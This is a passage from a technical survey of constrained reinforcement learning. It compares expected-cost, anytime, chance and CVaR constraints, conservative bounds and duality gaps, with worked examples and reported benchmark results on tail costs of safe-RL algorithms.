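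With a chance constraint, a smaller budget may not produce a safe policy. Suppose the first cost is $B$ with probability $\delta$, the tolerance is also $\delta$, and the solver's budget is anything below $B$. Runs that start with this cost have already exceeded the solver's budget, so further costs in those runs don't affect the constraint. The optimal policy takes the risky action in exactly those runs, bringing their total cost to $2B$.

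McMahan and Zhu also prove that the best achievable reward can jump as the budget changes. If an action earns reward $x$ and has cost $B$, an agent whose budget is even slightly below $B$ cannot take it, and its reward falls from $x$ to 0. Under an expected-cost limit, an agent with a smaller budget $b$ could take the action with probability $b/B$, so its reward would fall smoothly. Randomizing doesn't help under an anytime constraint, because they show that for any randomized policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and has no higher cost in its worst run. The proof of strong duality in the previous section relied on a concave perturbation function, so it does not carry over to anytime constraints.

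Finding the optimal policy is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness in the environment. The proof turns the knapsack problem into an anytime-constrained one. At each step the agent sees an item and takes it or leaves it, with the item's value as the reward, its weight as the cost and the knapsack's capacity as the budget. Suppose the capacity is 10 and there are three items, one with weight 6 and value 12 and two with weight 5 and value 9 each. The best selection is the two lighter items, worth 18. Under an expected-weight limit, an optimal policy always takes the heavy item and takes one light item with probability 0.8. Its average value is 19.2, but in 80% of runs the items it takes weigh 11, which is over capacity.

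With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this with an agent that must assign a list of whole numbers, one at a time, to two accounts, each with a budget of half the total. A feasible policy would have to split the list into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-hard problem. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee a feasible policy within any given distance of the optimum unless P = NP.

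### What a linear cost cannot express

Designers can keep the linear program and change the cost of each step, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove limits on what this can achieve. They state their results for rewards, but an expected discounted cost has the same form. Suppose the designers want a run with twice the damage to count four times as much, so that rare disasters weigh more heavily. They would need a per-step cost whose total is the square of the original total. Skalse and Abate show that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two per-step rewards that rank all runs in the same order have totals that differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. Squaring preserves the order of nonnegative totals but does more than rescale and shift them, so no per-step cost can produce the squared total. The same is true of the exponential and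 logarithmic functions that economists use to model aversion to risk.

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. In a particular environment, many of these sequences are impossible, so a suitable cost may exist. For instance, if each state can be reached in only one way, the cost of a state can depend on the whole history that led to it. But designers would need to know the environment in detail to construct such a cost, and it would not carry over to another environment.

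Skalse and Abate also consider requirements about what an agent could do, which they call modal. One is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. In a known environment, designers can list the states the agent can't return from and penalize entering them. But except in trivial cases, no single reward function works in all environments. This matters for safety because a simulator may underestimate risk, so an agent trained in one may do better to avoid states close to danger as well as the dangerous states themselves.

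Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, compare the average over infinitely many runs with what happens in one. Let $x$ be a run's own visit frequencies and $F$ a convex function of them. By Jensen's inequality,

$$F(\mathbb{E}[x]) \le \mathbb{E}[F(x)],$$

with equality if $F$ is linear. A limit on expected cost is linear, so it makes no difference whether one averages the visits or the costs. A per-run limit is different. It requires the excess cost, $F(x) = \max(0, \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) - d)$, to be zero in every run, so that $\mathbb{E}[F(x)] = 0$. The expected-cost limit requires only $F(\mathbb{E}[x]) = 0$.

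The difference also affects the convex constraints of Ying and colleagues, such as a requirement to stay close to a trusted policy's visit frequencies. Suppose the trusted policy divides every run equally between two rooms. An agent that picks one room by coin toss and stays there for the whole run matches those frequencies on average, though none of its runs resembles the trusted policy's. Mutti and colleagues show that the loss from optimizing for infinitely many runs, when only $n$ will take place, is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the guarantee is weakest for a system that runs once. In a small imitation task, the best policy for a single run used its history to match an expert's frequencies exactly every time, while the best policy for infinitely many runs sometimes missed them.

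### Costs in the worst tenth of runs

The results so far concern worst cases, which may be rare in practice. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the cost of trained policies in their worst episodes, where an episode is one run of a policy. They tested five standard algorithms designed to limit expected cost, on three simulated tasks in which a robot navigates among hazards. The cost budget was 25, and an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. They evaluated the final policy of each training run on 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the costs of the ten worst. The table gives averages over one to four training runs.

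| Task | Algorithm | Return (total reward) | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
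| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the nine rows the mean cost was also over budget, so training failed to meet even the relaxed constraint. Since this failure is visible in the mean, those eight rows are not evidence that averages conceal danger.

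The exception is CPO, whose mean cost of 19 is within budget although its worst tenth of episodes averages 139 and accounts for about 73% of its total cost. Tetteh and Fleming found two similar cases on a fourth navigation task, PointPush1. Their own method, OQ-SAC, had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth cost of 204, and SAC-Lagrangian had 8 and 76. Since the worst tenth can average at most ten times the mean, nearly all the cost in both cases came from one episode in ten. (204 is more than ten times 20 only because of rounding.) All three policies had low returns. CPO's was 2.9, compared with about 25 for other algorithms on the same task, and the two on PointPush1 were roughly zero. The navigation results therefore include no policy that does its task well, meets the budget on average and has a dangerous tail.

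Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget by tightening the constraint in four ways. One restricted the agent according to predictions of which states were still safe, another added the remaining budget to the state, and the other two penalized estimates of tail cost. They made 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, each with a single random seed. As the penalties grew, returns fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. Only 17 of the PointGoal1 policies, including an unconstrained one for comparison, had the standard 100-episode evaluation, and none was safe in the tail. Evidence from the other runs comes from training logs, some of which contain only mean costs. The study doesn't establish why tightening failed or rule out a policy that is both safe and useful.

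The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, where a simulated body has to move without exceeding a speed limit and each step above it adds 1 to the cost. OQ-SAC kept the worst-tenth cost within budget for every seed on three tasks and for four of five seeds on the fourth. On HalfCheetah it earned a return of about 2,870 with zero cost, while SAC-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 308. A variant that penalized only the mean cost also kept the worst-tenth cost within budget for every seed on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested it.

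Even a smaller budget could work on these tasks. SAC-Lagrangian, trained on HalfCheetah with a target of 10 instead of 25, had a worst-tenth cost of zero and a return of 1,693, though with only one seed. McMahan and Zhu's theorem shows that lowering the budget can fail badly, but it need not fail on every task.

One plausible explanation is that an agent can move quickly while respecting a speed limit at every step, but in a crowded layout the direct route to the goal may lead through hazards. Tetteh and Fleming tested this by varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With two hazards, the return was about zero and the worst-tenth cost was 116, even though 94% of episodes were within budget. The test used one seed and found no safe setting, so the explanation remains uncertain.

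### When an average is the right limit

An average is a sensible limit when one party bears the costs of many runs, as with energy bills or wear on machines, and no single run can do irreparable harm. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 independent production runs a year, and the wear per run has a mean of 25 units and a standard deviation of 50. The year's average will be within one unit of 25 about 95% of the time. Requiring every run to stay at or below 25 would reduce output without saving the factory anything.

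Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise consider cumulative budgets natural for fuel or total exposure, but less so for limits on a joint's torque or a robot's speed, where staying well under the limit at one moment does not make up for exceeding it at another. Fuel can need either kind of limit. A fleet owner cares about average consumption, but as McMahan and Zhu point out, a car needs enough fuel on every trip, not just on average.

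A per-run limit can also be too strict. If every available action has some chance, however small, of a cost above the budget, no policy meets the limit with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues advocate per-run limits but accept that these are too restrictive for some applications. A limit on CVaR is stricter than a limit on the average but looser than a per-run limit.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

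An agent with a per-run limit has to know how much of that limit is left. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that can go left, which brings a reward and a unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. Say the reward is 1 and the damage limit is 4. The best policy goes left four times and then right. An agent that can't remember its damage has to go right immediately, because if it has any chance of going left, it has some chance of doing so five times. If the limit applied only to expected damage, this agent would go left with probability 0.8 each time. It would earn 4 on average, as the best policy does, but take more than 4 units of damage in about 33% of runs.

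Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state and update it after each step:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ compensates for the lower weight of later costs. While $z_t \ge 0$, the agent receives its ordinary reward, and once the budget is exceeded, it receives a large penalty instead. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on this enlarged problem without modification. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy that avoids the penalty is also optimal for the original problem with its per-run limit. In practice the penalty must be finite, and the theorem guarantees only that the optimal values converge to the correct ones as the penalty grows.

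The enlarged state works because it records whether a run has overspent its budget. The per-run limit then requires the expected number of steps with an overspent budget to be zero, which is a linear constraint on the occupancy measure of the enlarged problem. Because the costs are nonnegative and the budget for this constraint is zero, the limit on the average is equivalent to the limit on every run. Castellano and colleagues use this to show that a policy needs only the current state and the remaining budget, not the rest of the history.

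They also compute the smallest budget $k^\star(s,a)$ with which the agent can safely take action $a$ in state $s$:

$$k^\star(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Big[\text{damage}(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^\star(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum is over every possible next state $s'$, and the damage is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. A policy that depends only on the state and the remaining budget is safe exactly when it never takes an action that needs more budget than is left. Its safety does not depend on how likely each possible transition is.

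McMahan and Zhu's version adds the accumulated cost to the state and removes every action that could take the total over budget. Standard methods then find an optimal policy for the anytime constraint, or determine that none exists. The drawback is that the problem grows with the number of different totals the agent might reach. There are few totals when costs are whole numbers and the budget is small, but the number can double with every step when costs are arbitrary decimals. In an experiment with 15 steps and random costs, there were up to $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ totals, and the computation took about a minute.

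Rounding the costs down to a grid makes the computation much faster. McMahan and Zhu's approximate method solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds. Its policies earn at least as much as the best safe policy but may exceed the budget by a small margin that the designers choose. Reducing the budget by that margin makes the policy safe again, but then it is only guaranteed to earn at least the best reward possible under the smaller budget, which may be much lower because of the jumps. On random knapsack problems of up to 50 steps, the two approaches earned similar rewards even in the worst of ten trials.

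Tomashevskiy turns the remaining budget into a limit on each action. The basic rule divides that budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action that costs more than the result. This keeps every run within budget as long as an action within the limit is always available and the cost estimates are accurate. But the rule is stricter than the original limit. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the agent may not spend more than 0.1 on its first step, even if it would spend nothing afterwards.

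Some methods track a budget without enforcing a limit on each run. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with agents that learn from recorded data, updates the budget using expected future costs. When a transition is worse than expected, the remaining budget rises by the same amount as the expected future cost. The average stays within the limit, but an unlucky run can exceed it. In a deterministic environment, the rule reduces to ordinary subtraction.

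A larger state also gives agents that learn by trial and error more to learn. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method may need less data, and that their approach does nothing to prevent violations during training. In the double pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced additional ones, probably for numerical reasons. When the researchers removed the remaining budget from the state and kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse.

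Their trained policies stayed within budget in every evaluated run of a simpler pendulum task, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some. In a more complex navigation environment, a few of their runs went over budget. Four of Tetteh and Fleming's 38 training runs used this approach on PointGoal1, with different budgets and penalties, and none of the four produced a policy that was safe in the tail. The equivalence theorem describes an optimal policy of the enlarged problem, which training may not find.

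## Conservative approximations, which keep safety and lose reward

A chance constraint limits the probability of an unsafe run to $\delta$. The linear program cannot in general enforce this limit directly, but designers can instead use a conservative approximation that is easier to compute, so that any error may reduce the reward but won't break the limit.

### Counting unsafe steps

Suppose a run has steps $0$ to $T$. The probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the steps' separate probabilities, which is known as the union bound:

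$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{P}(s_t \text{ is unsafe}) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

The right side is an ordinary expected cost. If designers limit it to $\delta$, they enforce the chance constraint with a linear condition.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* starts from an outer relaxation, the per-step probability of safety averaged over the run, and raises the required average from $1-\delta$ to $1-\delta/(T+1)$. This allows at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per run in expectation, which makes the approximation conservative. The paper proves that a policy meeting this stricter requirement exists whenever some policy keeps the whole run safe with probability at least $1-\delta/(T+1)$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a run of 500 steps and a $\delta$ of 1%, it requires a policy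 that fails in at most one of every 50,000 runs on average.

The expected number of unsafe steps is the failure probability times the average number of unsafe steps in a failed run. If each failed run has 20 unsafe steps, the constraint limits the failure probability to $\delta/20$. A robot can easily take 20 unsafe steps in a failed run. The humanoid controllers that Mestres and colleagues trained act 50 times a second, so a bad posture lasting 0.4 seconds is 20 unsafe steps. Designers who would accept failures in 1% of runs then get a policy that fails in at most 0.05%, and lose any reward that the extra risk could have earned.

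When a failed run has only one unsafe step, as when a crash ends the run, the approximation loses nothing. In other tasks, designers can get the same result by adding a flag to the state that records whether the run has already been unsafe, and assigning a cost only to the first unsafe step. The expected cost then equals the failure probability exactly, but the agent receives at most one cost signal per run. Mestres and colleagues found that training directly on whether the whole run was safe tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse, so they used a per-step cost instead.

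### How discounting undoes the safety

The union bound gives every step the same weight, but reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts $0.99^{500} \approx 0.66\%$ as much as one at step 0. Suppose designers limit the expected discounted number of unsafe steps to 0.01, intending to allow failures in 1% of runs. A policy that is unsafe only at step 500, but in every run, has an expected discounted number of about 0.0066 and satisfies the limit.

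Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on the damage for a version that also discounts the allowance of $\delta/(T+1)$ per step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \frac{\delta}{T+1} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t.$$

Every unsafe step has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$, so the undiscounted count is at most $\gamma^{-T}$ times the discounted one. It follows that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \kappa\,\delta, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{-t}.$$

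For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 500$, $\kappa$ is about 30, so a constraint meant to allow a 1% failure rate can allow about 30%. A policy that is safe until the last step and then fails in 30% of runs reaches this bound. With $\gamma = 0.999$, $\kappa$ is only about 1.3.

The correction is to divide the allowance per step by $\kappa$, which limits the discounted count to $\delta\gamma^T$. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* derives the same limit for tasks with no fixed end, where the guarantee holds only up to a time $T$ that the designers choose. The corrected constraint is very strict about early failures, which carry full weight. If all of a policy's violations happen at step 0, it may fail in at most $0.0066\,\delta$ of runs, or about one in 15,000 when $\delta$ is 1%.

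Mestres and colleagues used discounting anyway because it worked better in practice. Their humanoid policies for walking, squatting and crawling violated the limits far less often than policies trained on reward alone. They acknowledge that some of the theory's assumptions did not hold in the experiments, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they measured.

### Three bounds on an expensive run

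A chance constraint can also limit how often a run's total cost $C$ exceeds the budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta.$$

If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives the simplest conservative approximation:

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{d}.$$

Keeping the expected cost within $\delta d$ is enough to satisfy the safety constraint. The linear program needs no other change, but when $\delta$ is 5%, its budget is only a twentieth of the actual budget $d$.

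Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost. If the mean $\mu$ is below the budget, then

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2}.$$

Cantelli's inequality gives the tightest bound that holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance. It can be much tighter than Markov's when costs cluster around their mean. With a mean cost of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and a budget of 25, Markov's inequality caps the probability of exceeding the budget at 0.4, and Cantelli's caps it at 0.038.

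The third approximation requires the average cost of the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs, the CVaR, to stay within budget. If it does, the mildest of those runs must be within budget too, and so must all the runs outside that fraction. This is the relation that Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, use for investment portfolios. They note that a low CVaR guarantees a low value at risk, which is the level that losses exceed with at most the chosen probability. CVaR has a convenient formula:

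$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(C) = \min_\eta \Big[\eta + \frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big].$$

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, show that CVaR is the tightest member of a large family of approximations. Each member comes from a nonnegative, nondecreasing convex function $\psi$ that equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 for positive numbers. For any $t > 0$, $\psi((C-d)/t)$ is at least 1 when a run exceeds the budget and at least 0 otherwise, so its average is at least the probability of exceeding the budget. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so $\psi(z) \ge 1 + az$ for some slope $a$. Since $\psi$ is also nonnegative, the smallest choice is $\max(0, 1+az)$, and changing $a$ has the same effect as changing $t$. This function gives the CVaR limit when $t$ is chosen optimally and Markov's inequality when $t$ is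 fixed at $d$.

The CVaR limit can be hard to compute even in simple cases, so Nemirovski and Shapiro also develop a looser approximation based on the exponential function. It is easier to compute when the sources of randomness are independent and have known distributions.

### A safe policy that all three bounds reject

Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 with probability 0.03 and zero otherwise. The budget is 25 and the allowed failure probability is 0.05. The mean is 3 and the variance is $0.03 \times 100^2 - 3^2 = 291$, so Cantelli's bound is $291/(291+22^2) \approx 0.38$.

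The CVaR is the average cost over the worst 5% of runs, which consists of the 3% with a cost of 100 and another 2% with zero cost. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) point out in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* that CVaR is in general a weighted average of the value at risk and the losses beyond it. Here the value at risk is zero, so the CVaR is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 100 = 60$.

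| Condition | This policy | Limit | Result | Passes if the probability of a cost of 100 is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 0.03 | 0.05 | Pass | 5% |
| Mean cost | 3 | 25 | Pass | 25% |
| Markov | 0.12 | 0.05 | Fail | 1.25% |
| Cantelli | 0.38 | 0.05 | Fail | 0.32% |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 60 | 25 | Fail | 1.25% |

All three conservative conditions rule out a policy that meets the chance constraint. The limit on the mean allows this policy, but would also allow one that fails in a quarter of its runs.

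Whether the policy meets the CVaR limit depends on the size of the failure costs. If each failure had a cost of 30 instead of 100, the CVaR would be 18 and the policy would pass. The chance constraint treats costs of 30 and 100 alike, so designers who care about the size of a failure may agree with rejecting the policy when the cost is 100.

A CVaR limit defines a convex safe set when averaging two decisions also averages their costs, as it does for two investment portfolios, but not when an agent chooses between policies at random. With the same budget of 25, suppose one policy always costs 25 and another costs 125 in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 25. If the agent chooses between them by coin toss, the worst 5% of runs consists of 0.5% with a cost of 125 and 4.5% with a cost of 25, for an average of 35. The mixture breaks the CVaR limit, although it exceeds the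 budget in only 0.5% of runs. Fixing $\eta$ in advance makes the constraint linear in the occupancy measure of a problem whose state includes the accumulated cost, but no single $\eta$ admits both of these policies.

### Training with the Cantelli bound

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) builds a training method, Canary, on the Cantelli bound. The paper shows that every policy that satisfies the Cantelli condition also satisfies the CVaR limit, so the Cantelli condition is more conservative. Tangri and Calliess choose it because it is easier to estimate. An algorithm that estimates the failure probability directly learns only from runs that fail, and one that estimates CVaR learns only from the worst few runs. As the allowed failure probability shrinks, these estimates become too noisy to guide training. The Cantelli bound needs only the mean and variance,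 which are estimated using every run that has a cost. This advantage would disappear in the worked example, where only 3% of runs have any cost.

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with other algorithms on three simulated tasks. EcoAnt has a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal has a robot that moves among hazards, and IcyLake has a small frozen grid with icy tiles to avoid. The safety constraint allowed at most 2% of runs to exceed the cost limit. Each algorithm trained 30 times with different random seeds, and the table shows averages over the second half of training.

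| Task (reward without a constraint) | Method | Runs over the cost limit | Seeds that met the 2% limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (1,321) | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO on failure probability | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal (69) | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO on failure probability | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
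| IcyLake (1.0) | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO on failure probability | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary was the safest method on every task and earned less reward than both alternatives in the table. It is unclear how much of that loss was avoidable, because nobody knows the best reward possible at a 2% failure rate. On EcoAnt, CPO earned two and a half times as much as Canary, but 3% of its runs exceeded the limit. CVaR-CPO also exceeded the 2% failure rate on EcoAnt. A true CVaR limit would have prevented this, so the errors must have come from estimation and training.

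The Cantelli condition does not explain all of Canary's safety. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended up violating the condition, so the theorem does not cover those policies. Most of them still met the chance constraint because the bound is loose. On EcoAnt, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. Cantelli's bound on the violation rate at that distance is about 2.6%, just over the limit, but the measured rate was 0.2%.

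Assuming that costs follow a bell curve can avoid this looseness, but the approximation may then no longer be conservative. For the EcoAnt policies, a bell curve predicts a failure rate of around one in a billion, which is about two million times too low. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead fits the tail with a distribution designed for extreme events.

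### A smaller budget for an expected-cost limit

Budget tightening is also useful when the requirement really is a limit on expected cost. An agent that learns from samples can only estimate its costs, so a policy that appears to meet the budget exactly may slightly exceed it. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) tightens the budget from $d$ to $d - m$, where the margin $m$ covers the estimation error.

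The margin costs little if some policy $\bar\pi$ stays well below the budget. Let $\xi$ be the amount by which it does so, and mix the occupancy measure of the best policy with that of $\bar\pi$, giving $\bar\pi$ a weight of $m/\xi$. The mixture costs at most $d - m$, so the best reward under the smaller budget satisfies

$$J^\star_{d-m} \ge J^\star - \frac{m}{\xi}\,\big(J^\star - J(\bar\pi)\big).$$

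For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most $m/\xi$, which is 0.05 when $\xi = 0.2$ and the margin $m$ is 0.01. Bai and colleagues prove that, with a suitable margin and enough samples, the expected violation is zero and the reward is as close to optimal as desired. Without the margin, they can guarantee only that the violation is small. In 200 simulations of a queue with limits on service and arrivals, the margin kept the average constraint values within the safe range and reduced reward only slightly.

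Their zero violation is an average over the random samples used in training as well as over the policy's runs. A single training run could still return a policy whose expected cost is over budget. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability for the policy that training returns. They also measure how much harder it is to allow no violation than to allow a small one. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and an allowed loss of reward $\varepsilon$, the number of samples needed from a simulator grows as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors:

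$$\text{violation up to } \varepsilon:\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{no violation}:\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\xi^2}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. If small violations are acceptable, the problem is no harder than one without a safety constraint. Vaswani and colleagues prove that when no violation is allowed, no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

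Guaranteeing zero violation takes more samples than allowing a small violation because a small error in the estimated cost can rule out the best policy. An error of $e$ can reduce reward by up to about $e/((1-\gamma)\xi)$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm has to estimate the cost to within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\xi$, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. If the largest margin $\xi$ is 10% of the highest possible total cost, zero violation takes about 100 times as many samples as a small violation. At 1%, it takes about 10,000 times as many.

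*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) finds the same pattern for agents that must learn by acting in their environment, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds it for long-run averages. In both papers, the guarantee of zero violation applies to the policy that training returns.

Staying within the expected-cost limit in every episode of learning is more demanding. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves a lower bound using two environments that look almost the same. In one, the most rewarding action is safe, and in the other, its cost is slightly above the limit. Until the agent can tell them apart, it has to mix in less rewarding actions, even if the most rewarding action turns out to be safe. Over $n$ episodes, the total loss grows at least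 in proportion to $\sqrt{n}/\xi$. The bound also has a second term, which is larger when the agent's initial safe policy is closer to the limit.

### When no policy passes

In the worst case, the approximation has no solution even though the original problem does. If every available policy has at least a 3% chance of a cost of 100, some may meet a 5% chance constraint, but none meets the Markov, Cantelli or CVaR condition in the table. Or suppose the best policy fails in 0.5% of runs and each failure lasts 20 steps. It meets a 1% chance constraint, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times the limit. With an expected-cost constraint, no policy is feasible if the margin is larger than $\xi$.

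Training algorithms often return a policy even then. When Canary finds no acceptable update near the current policy, it reduces the Cantelli violation as far as it can. If the mean cost is also too high, it reduces that instead. Tangri and Calliess note that no type of update guarantees a policy that meets the chance constraint.

A conservative approximation can be infeasible even when the original problem is feasible, but if an outer relaxation is infeasible, the original problem is too. When the approximation has a solution, an outer relaxation gives an upper bound on how much reward the approximation loses. *Convex relaxations of chance constrained optimization problems* (2011) develops such relaxations for chance constraints. The method is practical when the constraint is linear in the random quantities and these are independent.

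### What testing adds

After training, designers can estimate a policy's failure probability directly from test runs. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 runs, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. If none of the 300 runs fails, designers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Testing can also justify accepting a policy that fails the bounds. If the policy in the worked example failed in 30 of 1,000 test runs, its failure rate would be below about 4% with 95% confidence, which is enough to accept it under the 5% limit. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that testing requires too many runs to be practical when the risk must be very small. Showing that a rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

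The calculation assumes that test conditions match those in use, and that the designers chose the policy before seeing the test results. If they test 20 policies that each fail in 1% of runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes 300 runs without failing. Designers need far more samples if they use the same ones to choose a policy and to establish its safety. Nemirovski and Shapiro discuss a method that draws random scenarios and requires the solution to be safe in all of them. For a convex problem with 200 decision variables and an allowed risk of 1%, the standard formula gives 285,063 as the number of scenarios needed for 99% confidence that the solution is safe.

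## When the duality gap is not zero

The proof of a zero duality gap requires that for any two policies, there is a third with exactly the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. That third policy may not exist if designers forbid randomization, use a small policy class, limit a different kind of cost, or demand safety in several possible environments at once. The dual value, which is the lowest upper bound that any Lagrange multiplier gives, can then be higher than the reward of every safe policy.

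### Policies that no price selects

Suppose the delivery robot that cannot toss a coin gets a third policy. The budget is still 1.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at price $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 | $4+\lambda$ |
| Medium | 6 | 1 | $6$ |
| Fast | 10 | 2 | $10-\lambda$ |

The medium policy is the best safe one, with a reward of 6. But at every value of the Lagrange multiplier, either the careful or the fast policy scores at least 7, so the medium policy never has the best score. The dual value is 7 and the gap is 1. A method that adjusts the multiplier and keeps the policy with the best score returns the unsafe fast policy when the multiplier is below 3 and the careful policy when it is above 3. The careful policy's reward is a third lower than the medium policy's.

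The dual value of 7 is the average reward the robot could earn by tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose between the careful and the fast policy. In general, with the penalty held fixed, a mixture of policies never scores higher than the best policy in it, so allowing the toss leaves every ceiling unchanged. The toss also makes the set of achievable averages convex, which closes the gap if Slater's condition holds. The size of the gap is therefore the extra reward that the toss would bring, which the agent can get only if it is able to randomize this way and the designers accept it.

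Ma and colleagues point out that an algorithm based on dual variables could still converge to the optimum when the duality gap is positive. But the usual proof of this convergence no longer applies.

### Policies that may not randomize

In the choice between fast and slow, the best safe policy went fast with probability 0.1. A deterministic agent must either always go fast, which has a safety cost of 1 and exceeds the budget of 0.1, or never go fast, so its best safe reward is 0. Each Lagrange multiplier gives the same upper bound as before, because the best response to it was already to go fast always or never. The dual value is therefore still 0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.1. If going fast earned 1,000 instead of 1, the gap would be 100 and the best safe reward would still be 0.

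The same reasoning applies to every finite CMDP. Fixing the Lagrange multiplier leaves an unconstrained MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. The dual value for deterministic policies therefore equals the highest reward a randomized policy can achieve while satisfying the safety constraint.

Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, but *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows how to approximate it to any chosen accuracy, in time that grows only polynomially with the problem size and that accuracy. The question had been open for nearly 25 years. The method finds a way to earn a given reward using as little of the budget as possible, rather than maximizing reward within the budget. It adds a demand to the state, the expected reward that the agent still has to earn. Each time the agent acts, it also sets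 a demand for every state it might reach next. Suppose the demand is 5, and an action earns 1 and leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The two new demands must then average at least 4. They could be 4 and 4, or 8 in A and 0 in B if earning reward uses much less of the budget in A.

With many possible next states, finding the lowest-cost combination of demands is a knapsack problem, which McMahan solves approximately by rounding. The method rounds rewards and not costs, so the error reduces the reward and the policy stays within its budget. The method handles a single limit, which can apply to the expected total cost, to the total cost of every run, or to the running total at every moment. It does not handle chance constraints or two limits at once, which cannot be approximated efficiently unless P = NP.

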